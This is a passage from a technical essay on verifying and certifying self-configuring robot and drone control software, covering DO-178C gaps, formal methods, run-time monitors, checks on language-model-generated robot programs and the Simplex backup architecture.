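Developers start from the system requirements, which cover what the equipment must do and how safely. They use these to write high-level software requirements, then low-level ones detailed enough to program from. For a known aircraft, a low-level requirement can be a number, such as the gain k that opposes a rotation. The makers of the four-rotor box cannot specify that number, because the right k depends on the control effectiveness b. They can only require the generator to choose a k that puts kb between, say, 5 and 20 per second on every admissible aircraft. This is a valid requirement, but its quality depends on the list of admissible aircraft, and testing one aircraft cannot show that the box meets it.

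Developers next trace each requirement to the code that implements it, to show that they have left nothing out, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement, to expose functions that nobody asked for. In the box, the line of code that multiplies the rotation rate by k traces to a requirement, but the value of k traces only to 450 milliseconds of sensor readings. If the generator also chooses the program's structure, whole rules can lack a requirement. For example, the robot Dexter's rule for using both hands on anything over 0.008 cubic metres came from the two sizes of ball in its training.

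Developers then derive tests from the requirements and write down the expected results before running the tests. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the tester of a learning system may not know what to expect, because the right output depends on what the system has learned. A tester could read k from the box's memory and calculate the command that should follow, but that test would check only whether the box multiplies correctly, not whether k is correct.

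There are also far too many learned states to test one by one. Jacklin's example has three parameters with five possible values each, which takes 125 simulations. (He gives 243, apparently by calculating 3⁵ instead of 5³.) The box has 52 fitted parameters, which would have about 2 × 10³⁶ combinations at five values each.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the rule "if the tilt exceeds 60 degrees and the sensor is healthy, stop the motors" needs three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. Coverage is informative when a programmer has written the program's behaviour as branches, but much of a learned program's behaviour is in its numerical parameters. One test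 fully covers the line "command = −k × rate", even if k has the wrong sign. A neural network is an extreme case because a single run can exercise nearly all of its code, whatever behaviour its weights produce.

Finally, the software that flies must behave like the software the developers tested. Freezing the box's generator does not ensure this, because every launch produces a new set of 52 parameters. DO-178C allows software to read its settings from a separate data file, but the developers must show that the file is correct and complete. The box's parameters are much like the contents of such a file, but the box writes them during flight.

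The box is still deterministic. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues) repeats the engineer Santhanam's point that adaptive software behaves identically whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. If the box logs its readings, its makers can replay a flight on the ground and get the same 52 numbers. But no two launches will provide exactly the same readings, so a replay is more useful for explaining an accident than for ruling out a future one.

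### Substitutes for the missing evidence

Wilkinson and colleagues worked through the standard's objectives for one example, a flight controller that adjusts its own parameters. The table summarizes the main difficulties they found and the substitutes they propose. Several of the substitutes are formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically instead of testing a sample of its behaviour.

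| Objective | Difficulty | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements at every level | What the software does depends on its operating history, and stability can get lost as engineers break requirements down | Mathematical models of the whole system that double as software requirements |
| Tracing between requirements and code | Links cannot show that all behaviour is intended | Formal proof that the code keeps the safety properties |
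| Known worst-case computing time and memory | Both can vary with what the system has learned | Limits on computing resources, with monitors in operation |
| Tests for normal and abnormal inputs | Too many learned states, and uncertain expected results | Test cases and expected results from formal methods, plus simulation |
| Structural coverage | It does not measure coverage of learned states | Proofs over all paths through the program, plus a new coverage measure |
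| Qualified tools | Hard to qualify a tool that generates adaptive code | None given |

Wilkinson and colleagues expected little or no extra difficulty with some other objectives, such as following coding standards. But two of the techniques they call for did not exist. One was the new coverage measure. The other was a way to sort learned states into a few classes whose members behave alike, so that one test could stand for many. For a single axis, the classes are the stable and unstable values of b/b̂, the ratio of true to estimated effectiveness, but Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no general way to find the classes for a complete controller.

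The row on tools matters for a self-configuring controller because, under DO-178C, a tool that automates part of the process must provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. A generator replaces the programmer. Developers can test the output of an ordinary code generator before release, but the box generates its program in a falling aircraft, so reviewers and testers have no finished program to examine beforehand.

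### A decade without an approved system

Jacklin, who worked at NASA, sorted the guidance in DO-178B into 25 topics and judged six of them harder for adaptive systems. These were the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the records of development. The records are a problem because engineers tend to tune a controller in simulation until something works, then document only the final design, although certification also needs the history of failed attempts.

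Some developers had argued that existing methods could satisfy every item in DO-178B. Jacklin accepted that a company could write all the required documents, but he objected that the standard has no measure of whether the plans are adequate. The FAA and the engineers it designates make that judgement, and they had no approved adaptive system to compare a new one with.

NASA later commissioned a wider survey from Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) extended the question to artificial intelligence and identified certification gaps for each type of algorithm. They attribute the difficulty of certifying these systems to the premise that developers must completely specify and verify a system's behaviour before anyone operates it.

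In the 2016 FAA study by Wilkinson and colleagues, NASA staff first surveyed the technology, and Honeywell staff then analysed DO-178B and DO-178C. The Honeywell team left out genetic algorithms and self-modifying software because these seemed extremely difficult to model. Its results therefore apply much better to the Delft box, which tunes a control law with a fixed structure, than to a generator that creates a program's structure. The team also ran out of resources before finishing the analysis.

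In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (January 2018), Nguyen found that the gaps Jacklin had identified were still open under DO-178C. Nobody had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace. NASA had drafted measures of stability and performance in 2009, but they still needed validation in simulation and flight. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Boeing was already using adaptive control in a production guided bomb, but a failure rate that is tolerable over a military range may be unacceptable above a city.

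### Requirements or convergence

The studies differ on what the main problem is. Wilkinson and colleagues say it is "principally one of how to develop correct and complete requirements". DO-178C provides a method for showing that code matches its requirements. If the requirements include a safe range for every learned value, developers can verify the code by much the same process, with more analysis and less testing. *Final Report - Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, by Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) of Honeywell, had already made this argument, so the 2016 study isn't independent support for it.

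Jacklin emphasizes convergence more, meaning that the learned values settle on the correct ones stably and soon enough. Convergence can fail because the data do not contain enough information to determine those values. To find six unknown weights, a learning program needs at least six independent sets of inputs, and two sensors whose readings always rise and fall together do not provide independent information. The Delft box avoids a similar problem by running its motors one at a time. If it always changed all four together, it could not separate their effects.

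Good performance can also make the learning worse, as it did in the Learn-to-Fly simulations. When the controller holds the aircraft steady, most of the variation in the data is sensor noise, and a controller that keeps learning may fit its model to the noise and become unstable. Nguyen also warns that a high learning rate reduces the delay that the control loop can tolerate.

Mathematicians usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target state and never increases as the system moves. For the one-axis aircraft, V = ω² will do. Its rate of change is

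dV/dt = 2ω(dω/dt) = −2kbω²,

which is negative whenever kb is positive and the aircraft is rotating. The proof holds for any positive kb, however small. If kb were 0.1 per second, the rotation would eventually stop, but an aircraft that lands after 1.7 seconds would have lost only 16 per cent of it. The proof also depends on the sign of b, which the box has to learn.

In this example, the correct requirement is easy to write: if there is no delay, the ratio b/b̂ must stay between 0 and 2. Most of the work is in showing that 450 milliseconds of data is enough to meet this requirement on every admissible aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues would not deny this, since the first safety objective on their list is stability and convergence. So part of the disagreement is about whether that work counts as writing requirements or as verifying them.

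Researchers disagree more deeply about what kind of evidence to use. Wilkinson and colleagues rely heavily on formal proof. Jacklin doubts that Lyapunov analysis will ever provide enough assurance for certification, because damage can invalidate the model behind the proofs and few certification officials can follow them. He considers detailed simulation more promising. Nguyen replies that simulation can find problems but never prove that none remain. The 1,000 successful Delft simulations support Nguyen, because they left out the airflow through the rotors and so could not reveal any problems it might cause.

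Writing better requirements looks much less promising when the generator also chooses the program's structure, because nobody can set a range for a parameter before the generator has created it.

### Moving part of certification to run time

In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (2008), Rushby proposes postponing some of the approval until the system is in operation. He treats adaptive systems as the extreme case of a general trend towards settling the final configuration later. Some software already gets its configuration at load time or reconfigures itself after a fault. He argues that if part of the design happens in operation, part of the assurance case should be made then too. He also objects that DO-178B focuses on whether code matches its requirements, and would rather analyse directly whether the code keeps the aircraft safe.

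The modest version monitors the assumptions in the safety case. If the case for the four-rotor box assumes motor lags below 60 milliseconds, the box would measure the lags and start a recovery when one is too long. In the ambitious version, software generates the controller by treating control as a game against the surroundings and searching for a strategy that always stays safe. Certifiers would examine the models and trust the search. Some methods can also produce a proof that a separate program could check. Rushby does not want either version to replace the checks before release.

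It is hard to choose what to monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks still held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the system gave control to the healthier one, but the computer it chose could no longer send commands to the pumps. That computer still calculated the right commands, so a monitor on its low-level requirements would not have detected the failure. Rushby suggests monitoring a condition closer to safety, such as whether the pumps run at least once an hour. The condition needs a deadline because a monitor cannot establish that something will never happen.

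Some assumptions are impossible to observe directly. The Boeing 777 near Perth had no reliable way to detect which of its accelerometers were faulty, and Rushby concedes that assumption monitoring would not have been feasible there. He proposes looking for unusual behaviour instead, by comparing how the software behaves in operation with a record of how it behaved in tests, but a newly generated program has no such record.

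Detecting a problem also helps only if something safe can take over. On an aircraft, engineers could use a conventional controller in normal flight and switch to an adaptive one after damage. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, calls automatic switching "impossible to certify in my view" and expects that pilots would never use a manual switch. He prefers to let an adaptive controller work within limits that a simpler, certified controller enforces. But on an unfamiliar aircraft, the simpler controller also needs the positions and directions of the motors, so a mistake in finding them could disable both controllers.

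### Whether generated software has fewer faults

Another argument is that generated software is safer to begin with. In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues describe IMPROV, a modular arm that programs itself after someone reassembles it. They cite estimates by Regan and Hamilton that newly written code contains about 50 defects per 1,000 lines, thoroughly tested code about 10, and code given extreme additional testing about 1. Since IMPROV needs no new hand-written code for each arrangement, they conclude that self-programming drastically reduces the probability of faulty software.

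The argument is reasonable if the alternative is code written quickly for each new arm. But people also wrote the generator, so the same estimates apply to it. At one defect per 1,000 lines, a 20,000-line generator would have 20 defects. Althoff and colleagues cite these estimates and programming errors at a robotics competition, but they cite no count of defects in self-programmed and hand-programmed arms. The estimates also leave out bad data. If a factory stores the wrong mass in one type of module, correct code will build a wrong model for every arm that contains that type.

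A single fault in a generator can affect every robot it programs. Suppose 100 factories each hire a programmer for one robot, and each program has an independent 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault. On average, one robot will be dangerous, and the chance that all 100 are is practically zero. If the factories instead share a generator with a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault that affects every robot, the average is still one. But there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 robots are dangerous, and otherwise none are.

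Sharing one generator among many robots also has advantages. Its makers can spend far more on testing it than any factory could spend on testing its own program, and when a fault appears in one robot, a single correction fixes it in all of them. This works best for faults that appear often, since a fault that affects only an unusual body may stay hidden for years.

A traditional protection, having two different programs do the same job, is also weaker when one generator writes both, because they may contain the same fault. Jacklin notes that even two independently designed adaptive controllers are difficult to compare, because they may reach the same final state by different routes.

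### Three targets for verification

The makers of the four-rotor box could seek evidence about the generator, each program it produces, or limits that a separate mechanism enforces.

For the generator, they would have to prove that, on every admissible aircraft, the fit gets the sign of each motor's effect right and estimates its size accurately enough. The proof would cover programs that have not been generated yet. But bounding the error of each estimate separately is not enough. Suppose the box estimates that each unit of command to motor 1 adds 1 unit of roll and 0.9 of pitch, and that each unit to motor 2 adds 0.9 of roll and 1 of pitch. To gain 1 unit of roll and lose 1 of pitch, the box raises motor 1 by 10 units and lowers motor 2 by 10. If both 0.9s should have been 1.1, every estimate has the right sign and is within a fifth of the true value, but the aircraft loses 1 unit of roll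 and gains 1 of pitch, doubling the error the command was meant to correct.

The makers could exclude aircraft on which two motors have such similar effects, or bound the table G as a whole. Either way, the proof would not cover aircraft outside the list, broken sensors, or physical effects missing from the equations.

The box could check each generated program's fitted gains before using them. If admissible motors have lags between 15 and 60 milliseconds, the Delft formula with a damping ratio of 0.8 gives feedback gains between about 6.5 and 26 per second. If a bad fit estimated a 26-millisecond lag as 2.6 milliseconds, the gain would be 150 per second, and the check would reject it. Without the check, the damping ratio would fall to about 0.25, and the rotation rate would overshoot its target by 44 per cent.

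This check shows that the gain is plausible, but a wrong value inside the range would pass. The gain would also pass if the fit had reversed the direction of every motor, because it depends only on the lag. To catch a reversal, the box has to compare its model's predictions with measured motion before the aircraft has fallen too far to recover.

An enforced limit could apply regardless of what the generated program does. For example, a separate circuit could stop the motors if the aircraft tilts more than 60 degrees. It would have to stay inactive during the launch, when a tumbling aircraft may pass that angle on every turn. The circuit could not level the aircraft, because that would require knowledge of the motors, which is in doubt. The makers can verify only that the motors lose power within a stated time after the measured tilt passes the limit. Cutting the power would keep a badly controlled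 aircraft from flying on at full power, but the aircraft would still fall, and the circuit would act too late if the tilt measurement was wrong.

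## Checking a generated program before it runs and after the robot changes

A generated program can go through several checks before it moves a robot. The fastest compare a few numbers with stored limits and take microseconds. The slowest examine every sequence of events that a model allows, which can take hours. The falling aircraft has time only for the fastest checks, while a reassembled factory arm can stay still until all of them are finished.

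### Parts, units and limits

The first check compares the body that the controller found with the list of admissible bodies. For the four-rotor box, the aircraft must have four working motors and also be able to hover. The rotors are numbered 1 to 4 around a square frame, and neighbouring rotors normally spin in opposite directions, so four equal pushes cancel all the turning effects. If someone fits rotor 4 with a motor and propeller that spin the wrong way, it still pushes upwards but twists the frame in the wrong direction. Roll, pitch and yaw then cancel only if rotors 1 and 3 are stopped and rotors 2 and 4 provide all the lift.

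A stopped rotor cannot slow down to correct a tilt, so the aircraft would be very hard to control. The box can detect this by checking that every motor runs at between, say, 20 and 80 per cent of its range in the hover. The check covers only the estimated body, so the real one may still be inadmissible if the estimate is wrong. It is most useful while the aircraft is on a tether, because an aircraft rejected in mid-air would fall.

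Static checks examine the program's text without running it. A unit checker gives every quantity a label, such as metres or radians per second, and follows the labels through the arithmetic. It reports an error if the program adds metres to millimetres. The same method works for frames of reference. The checker reports an error if the program adds a position measured from the camera to one measured from the robot's base without first converting one of them. A pass shows that the program uses its labels consistently, but not that the labels are correct, so a program still passes if a descriptor labels a gyroscope's output as radians per second when it is in degrees per second.

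Interval analysis checks limits by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a program sends the command 4(x − 0.2), where the reading x is between 0 and 1. The command is then between −0.8 and 3.2, so the check rejects the program if the motor's limit is 2. The check covers every reading in the range, but simple versions treat each appearance of x as independent. They give x − x a range of −1 to 1 instead of 0, and so reject some safe programs. An SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, avoids this mistake. It can search for a reading in the range that breaks the limit, and if it proves that none exists, the limit holds for the whole range.

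### Running the program on the self-model

Some faults depend on how a program's steps combine with the robot's surroundings. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes errors in programs that language models wrote for an industrial arm. These errors, including a wrong height for releasing an object, appeared only when the programs ran in a simulated workstation. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) checked both a drone program's text and its simulated flight, using language models for part of the judgement. Success on 20 navigation tasks rose from 55 to 95 per cent, but these tests were also run in simulators.

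A successful simulation shows that the program works on the self-model from the starting points tried. But an inaccurate self-model can agree with the controller's own calculations, as Chen and Tan found, so a better test compares the model's predictions with measurements that were not used to fit it. The Delft box, for example, could fit its model to each motor's response to the two step commands it sends, then check how well the model predicts the response to the ramp that follows.

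A check also depends on which quantity the simulation measures. *RoboCritics* (2026) presents software that checks the simulated movements of programs written by language models for excessive joint speed and for places where the arm could pinch someone. The software estimates a joint's speed from how fast a point on the link moves through the room. If a shoulder turns at 0.5 radians per second, a wrist 0.8 metres away moves at 0.4 metres per second even though the wrist joint is still. For joint limits, the controller should use the joint angles.

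In *Computer-Aided Compositional Design and Verification for Modular Robots*, Tosun, Jing and colleagues built checks into a design tool for robots that people assemble from identical modules. Each module has four motorised joints. A library stores assemblies with their behaviours, so a user can join two cars and an arm to make a digger, then run both cars' driving behaviours in parallel. This one-line program moves 28 joints. The largest example, a four-legged robot with an arm on top, has 29 modules.

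A behaviour that is safe on one assembly may not be safe on a larger one. An arm on top of a walking robot changes its balance, for instance, and two behaviours may use the same joint. At regular intervals in the planned motion, the software therefore makes these checks:

1. It looks for conflicting commands to the same joint.
2. It calculates where every module will be, treats each as a sphere, and looks for collisions.
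3. It checks that the centre of mass is above the area between the points that touch the ground.
4. It uses a physics simulator to find connections that would break and joints that cannot reach their targets.

In examples by Tosun and colleagues, the tool detected a walker with two legs facing the wrong way, legs that swung into each other, and a long arm that broke its connection. The spheres can produce false alarms. A user may ignore these, but an unattended controller would need a more exact method to overrule them.

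The tool can also miss a collision that happens between two checks. Suppose two modules, treated as spheres 10 centimetres across, pass each other at a relative speed of 1 metre per second, with their centres 9 centimetres apart at the closest point. They overlap for 87 milliseconds, so a check every 100 milliseconds may not detect it. Requiring the centres to be at least 15 centimetres apart at every check would catch such collisions, but it would also cause more false alarms.

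Tosun and colleagues left tests on physical modules for later work. Their programs could not contain conditions or respond to any sensors except joint-angle sensors. A program that reacts to its surroundings can follow many paths, and simulating a few of them leaves the rest unchecked.

### Checking every sequence of events

Model checking explores all of those paths in a simplified model. Consider a robot that moves between a store, a room and a charging dock, arranged in a row. It takes one turn to move to the next place, and it must never enter the room while the room is closed. Suppose a generated program checks the door, spends a turn picking up a load and then enters. A model checker would find this sequence:

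1. The room is open, and the robot checks it.
2. The room closes while the robot picks up the load.
3. The robot enters the closed room.

A simulation could easily miss the fault if the room rarely closes. The model checker also returns the sequence as a counterexample, which the generator can use to correct the program. If it finds no counterexample after exploring every state, the program never breaks the rule in the model. The proof assumes that the model includes everything the surroundings can do and that the real code behaves like the model.

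Each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of possible states. This example has 48 states, because the robot can be in three places and there are two possibilities each for the door, the robot's record of the door, the battery and the load. Adding 20 more yes-or-no facts would increase that to about 50 million. Model checkers can represent many states at once in a compact form, but a model of a whole robot usually still has to leave out most of the physics.

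*Safe-ROS* (2025) distinguishes checking a model of a program from exploring the execution paths of the program itself. The second method avoids errors in translating the program into a model. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) checks behaviour trees, which are diagrams that determine which routine a robot runs next. It reduces the risk of translation errors because it can generate Python or Haskell code from the description it checked. The proof applies to that code only if the code generator is correct, and the routines in the tree still need their own checks.

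### Generating a controller from the rules

Synthesis starts with the rules and produces a controller that satisfies them, so the controller is correct by construction. Engineers often write the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as G for "always" and F for "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the robot in the example, two rules are

G(battery low → F at dock)

G(entering the room → room open).

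The first requires the robot to reach the dock at some point after every low-battery warning. The second forbids it from entering a closed room. The software treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings set the state of the door and the battery on each turn, and then the robot chooses its move.

With only these two rules, the software may produce a robot that obeys both but does no work because it never leaves the dock. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) warns that a formal guarantee shows only that a program meets its specification, and that the specification itself is easy to get wrong. Here the engineer needs a third rule requiring the robot to keep returning to the store.

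Now no controller can satisfy the rules. If the battery runs low while the robot is at the store, the surroundings can keep the room closed forever. The engineer therefore adds an assumption that the room never stays closed for more than three turns in a row. Working backwards from the dock, the software can then calculate the longest possible journey from each position:

| Situation after the battery warning | Robot's move | Most turns needed to reach the dock |
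|---|---|---|
| In the room | Go to the dock | 1 |
| At the store, room open | Enter the room | 2 |
| At the store, room closed for the third turn | Wait | 3 |
| At the store, room closed for the second turn | Wait | 4 |
| At the store, room closed for the first turn | Wait | 5 |

If the battery lasts at least five turns after the warning, the robot always reaches the dock in time. If it lasts only four, the software reports that no controller exists and returns a counterstrategy, a way the surroundings could behave that would make any controller fail. Here, the warning comes when the robot reaches the store, and the room is closed for the next three turns.

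The guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot obeys the rules". If a cleaner locks the room for the weekend, the assumption is false, so the statement is true whatever the robot does, and the proof provides no protection. The table has no row for a fourth closed turn, so the robot might wait until its battery dies, or the software might treat the missing row as an error and do something else. Synthesis may also produce a controller that parks the robot against the door to keep it closed, if the robot can do that, because making the assumption false also satisfies the statement.

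*INPROVF* (2025) addresses controllers whose assumptions have failed. A language model proposes new skills, and formal software checks whether the robot can now meet its specification. If it still can't, the software turns the counterstrategy into plain-language feedback for the model's next attempt. For the locked room, the model might propose reaching the dock through another door, but that works only if the robot can open that door.

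Synthesis can require a lot of computation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that even reasoning about common temporal-logic formulas is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. With known methods for problems this hard, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Engineers can reduce it by restricting the kinds of rules they use or by simplifying the model.

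The proof also does not cover the translation from ordinary language to formal rules. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a test with 60 instructions covering 20 control problems. A language model got 7 right when it tried to solve the problems directly and 34 when it wrote code for a synthesis tool instead. Adding a second model to check the code raised the number to 39. In one failure, the language model entered the obstacles incorrectly, so the robot's path was wrong. The synthesis tool could not detect this error because the incorrect obstacles were part of its input.

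### Formal checks on language-model programs

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) converts robot programs written by a language model into diagrams of states and transitions, then checks them with a model checker. Its model of the surroundings allows any combination of sensor readings to follow any other. This avoids assumptions about how they behave, but it can raise false alarms about sequences that could never happen.

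Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that is meant to avoid checking long programs as a whole. It states that if each of several programs obeys a safety rule, and the step from one program to the next does not break the rule, then running them in sequence obeys it too. This is true for rules about a single moment, such as staying out of closed rooms, but not for all rules that depend on earlier events, which require a check of the combined program. Suppose a robot may lift at most three loads before its motors cool. Two programs each pause, lift two loads and pause again. Each program obeys the rule, and so does the pause between them, but together they lift four loads. The theorem's proof misses this because it treats the second program as if nothing had happened before it.

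In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) use one language model to write a farm robot's mission and a separate one to write the formula used to check it, both from the same instructions. Software generates examples of missions that satisfy the formula, and a language model from another company judges whether they match the user's intention. A model checker then checks whether the mission satisfies the formula. Apart from the instructions, the first two models share only the number of tasks at first, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial information biased them. An ambiguous instruction could still lead both models to the same misinterpretation.

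Their formulas also leave out the "always" operator, so that a finite example can show that the robot has completed its task. Such a formula can require the robot to stay out of a closed room until the mission ends, but not forever. Somebody must also include that requirement, and a user who asks for a temperature reading may not mention it.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks the instruction before it checks the plan. A language model lists possible hazards, and the software matches these to safety rules that people wrote. A fixed procedure then accepts the instruction, rejects it or asks for more information. If SafeGate accepts the instruction, the software goes through the resulting plan step by step, tracking facts such as what the robot is holding, and uses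 an SMT solver to check the rules. It can repeat these checks while the robot moves.

Obi and colleagues compared the first part of SafeGate, which judges instructions, with two language models and two earlier safety systems:

| System | Unsafe instructions accepted, of 100 | Safe instructions blocked, of 83 | Ambiguous instructions that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28% |
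| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate had no failures on 100 clearly unsafe instructions and raised few false alarms, although its true failure rate on such instructions could still be as high as about 3 per cent. It did much worse on ambiguous instructions, for which the correct response was to ask for clarification. The comparison with SELP somewhat favours SafeGate, because SELP was designed to plan tasks that are already safe. These figures do not measure how well the solver checks finished plans. Obi and colleagues describe tests of that part on a real robot only qualitatively, and they do not report computing time.

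Formal checks of small programs can be very fast. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports that auditing each program a language model generated for an industrial process took a median of 0.05 seconds and at most 0.24 seconds. That would be quick enough for an arm at rest, but it would use much of the time available to the falling aircraft.

Faults in the audit tool initially made 22 programs appear to break their limits. More seriously, the tool wrongly reported one rule as proved for 63 programs, including the best one. When it reached code it could not translate, it used an old value to complete the proof. The researchers corrected these faults before producing their final results. A safer tool would stop and report "not proved" when it reaches code it does not support.

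A high detection rate can also be misleading if most of the programs are wrong. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) evaluates a verifier on 1,260 programs for computer administration. The verifier accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 (92 per cent) of the 926 incorrect ones. But it also accepted the other 70 incorrect programs, so one in five of the programs it accepted was wrong. Some of these did the required job but also did something extra, such as restarting the computer every time instead of only when necessary. In a robot's program, an unrequested movement could be the most dangerous part.

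The language model could also write a proof along with the program, so that a small, well-tested checker only has to confirm the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates from 27 to 82 per cent, depending on the programming language, for non-robot tasks that typically need fewer than 100 lines. A failed proof causes delay but does not reduce safety. However, a correct proof of the wrong requirement can still let a dangerous program through.

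### What a repair or replacement invalidates

Each of these results applies to only one program on one body. When someone replaces a part, the controller may not have time to repeat every check. The University of Tulsa's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes identifying which proofs the change affects. Engineers record the variables and conditions that each original proof relies on, and insert checkpoints in the program where those conditions must hold. The software then simulates a planned repair, and if a condition fails at a checkpoint, the old proof may no longer apply.

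The report's first example is a simulated traveller on a grid. Its fuel must stay between a minimum and a maximum, it must never enter an enemy's square, and it must eventually move if it can. After a fault in the fuel line, one repair plan halves the maximum fuel level. The traveller already has more fuel than the new maximum, so the first fuel check fails. This invalidates the proof about fuel and the proof about movement, which relies on the fuel proof.

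A second plan stops the traveller for five moves by emptying its list of available squares. All three proofs still hold, because the traveller only has to move if the list contains a square. This is reasonable for a short repair, but a plan that emptied the list permanently would also pass, because the method doesn't check whether the repaired system is still useful, only whether the proof still applies.

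In another example, a stock-monitoring system loses its network connection and stores its readings until the connection returns. The proof fails if each reading must reach the remote database on the next step, but it still holds if the reading only has to arrive eventually. The University of Tulsa team concludes that flexible requirements hold up better when a system adapts, though a reading that arrives a month late would also satisfy the looser requirement.

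The method depends on a complete record of what each part of the program can change. To limit the number of checkpoints, the team ignored variables outside each routine's documented effects, and they acknowledge that a repair affecting one of these variables could go unnoticed. Automatic repairs can be drastic, as with two produced by Darjeeling, a tool that searches for changes to faulty code. One removed the check for enemies, and the other simply marked the traveller's target as collected.

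The four-rotor box could keep a similar record of which measurements each result uses:

| Change | Results to redo | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|
| New propeller on motor 2 | Motor 2's column of G, its lag and feedback gain, the hover direction | The other columns of G, the sensor's position |
| New gyroscope | All of G, the hover direction, the sensor's position | The motor lags and gains |
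| Heavy load attached off-centre | All of G, the hover direction, the sensor's distance from the centre of gravity | The motor lags and gains |
| New version of the generator | Every generated program and its checks | The raw measurements |

Any proof about the generator still holds after a propeller is replaced, provided the aircraft is still admissible. A legal duty to seek new approval may apply even if the technical evidence is unchanged. Damage is harder to handle than replacement because no record changes when a propeller cracks. The box can detect the damage only when the aircraft stops moving as the self-model predicts.

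BRASS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, funded work on software that adapts when its hardware changes. *Charles River's PRINCESS incorporates machine learning and probabilistic modeling* describes one BRASS project, which used the REMUS 600 underwater vehicle as an example. PRINCESS adapted the vehicle's software to upgraded or deteriorating sensors and changed how it controlled the vehicle after failures such as the loss of a battery. It also generated parts of the operating system to suit new computer hardware. Charles River Analytics reports successful demonstrations but gives no measurements.

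To handle changes in control, Charles River Analytics used probabilistic verification to keep the vehicle from adopting dangerous plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this method generally replaces "the rule always holds" with "the rule holds with probability at least p". The result depends on the probabilities in the model. If a mission has ten stages that each succeed independently with probability 0.999, the whole mission succeeds with probability of about 0.99. If damage reduces each stage to 0.99, that falls to about 0.90, and a controller still using the old figure would put the risk of failure at about 1% instead of 10%.

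### Certificates that depend on other parts

Trapp and Schneider also developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which let components determine their guarantees when they are connected. Engineers write and assess each certificate before release. It lists the guarantees a component can offer and the conditions for each. A condition may be a guarantee from another component or evidence available only in operation, such as a test result. At connection, the components only have to evaluate the conditions, which takes very little computation.

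For the four-rotor box, a certificate could work like this:

1. If the gyroscope guarantees a delay below 5 milliseconds and the test of the motors succeeds, the box guarantees to stop a tumble within one second.
2. Otherwise, the box guarantees only to cut the motors' power within 50 milliseconds of detecting a fault.

If someone replaces the gyroscope with one whose certificate guarantees only that the delay stays within 12 milliseconds, the box can offer only the second guarantee. If the mission computer's certificate requires the first guarantee for flight near people, it then restricts the aircraft to an empty test range. Nobody has to repeat the full safety analysis, because the engineers have already assessed both cases.

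This works only for conditions that the engineers thought to include. Like descriptors, certificates need a shared vocabulary, and they can miss a sensor fitted upside down unless they include a mounting condition and a test for it. Two components can also each meet all their conditions and still interfere with each other, for instance if a new motor vibrates at a frequency that disturbs the gyroscope.

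## Enforcing safety limits while the robot runs

Another approach is to prove correct a smaller mechanism that can overrule the generated program, rather than the program itself. The robot then stays safe however bad the program is, provided that the mechanism acts in time and has something safe to switch to.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Sorting a list is a simple example of the idea. Suppose a program sorts with a fast but unproven method, and a simple checker then checks that the items are in order and that none is missing. If the check fails, or the fast method takes too long, the program discards the result and sorts the original list with a slower method that has been proven correct. The output is always correct, and a fault in the fast method only delays it.

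Crenshaw (2008) describes how Lui Sha used this principle in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The design, known as the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them.

A robot cannot undo a movement, so the system has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which satisfy all the safety limits, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the robot within those limits from then on. A robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 10 centimetres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything. But if it can't stop within 10 centimetres, the state is not recoverable.

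If the backup brakes with a deceleration a, a robot moving at speed v stops in a distance of

d = v²/(2a).

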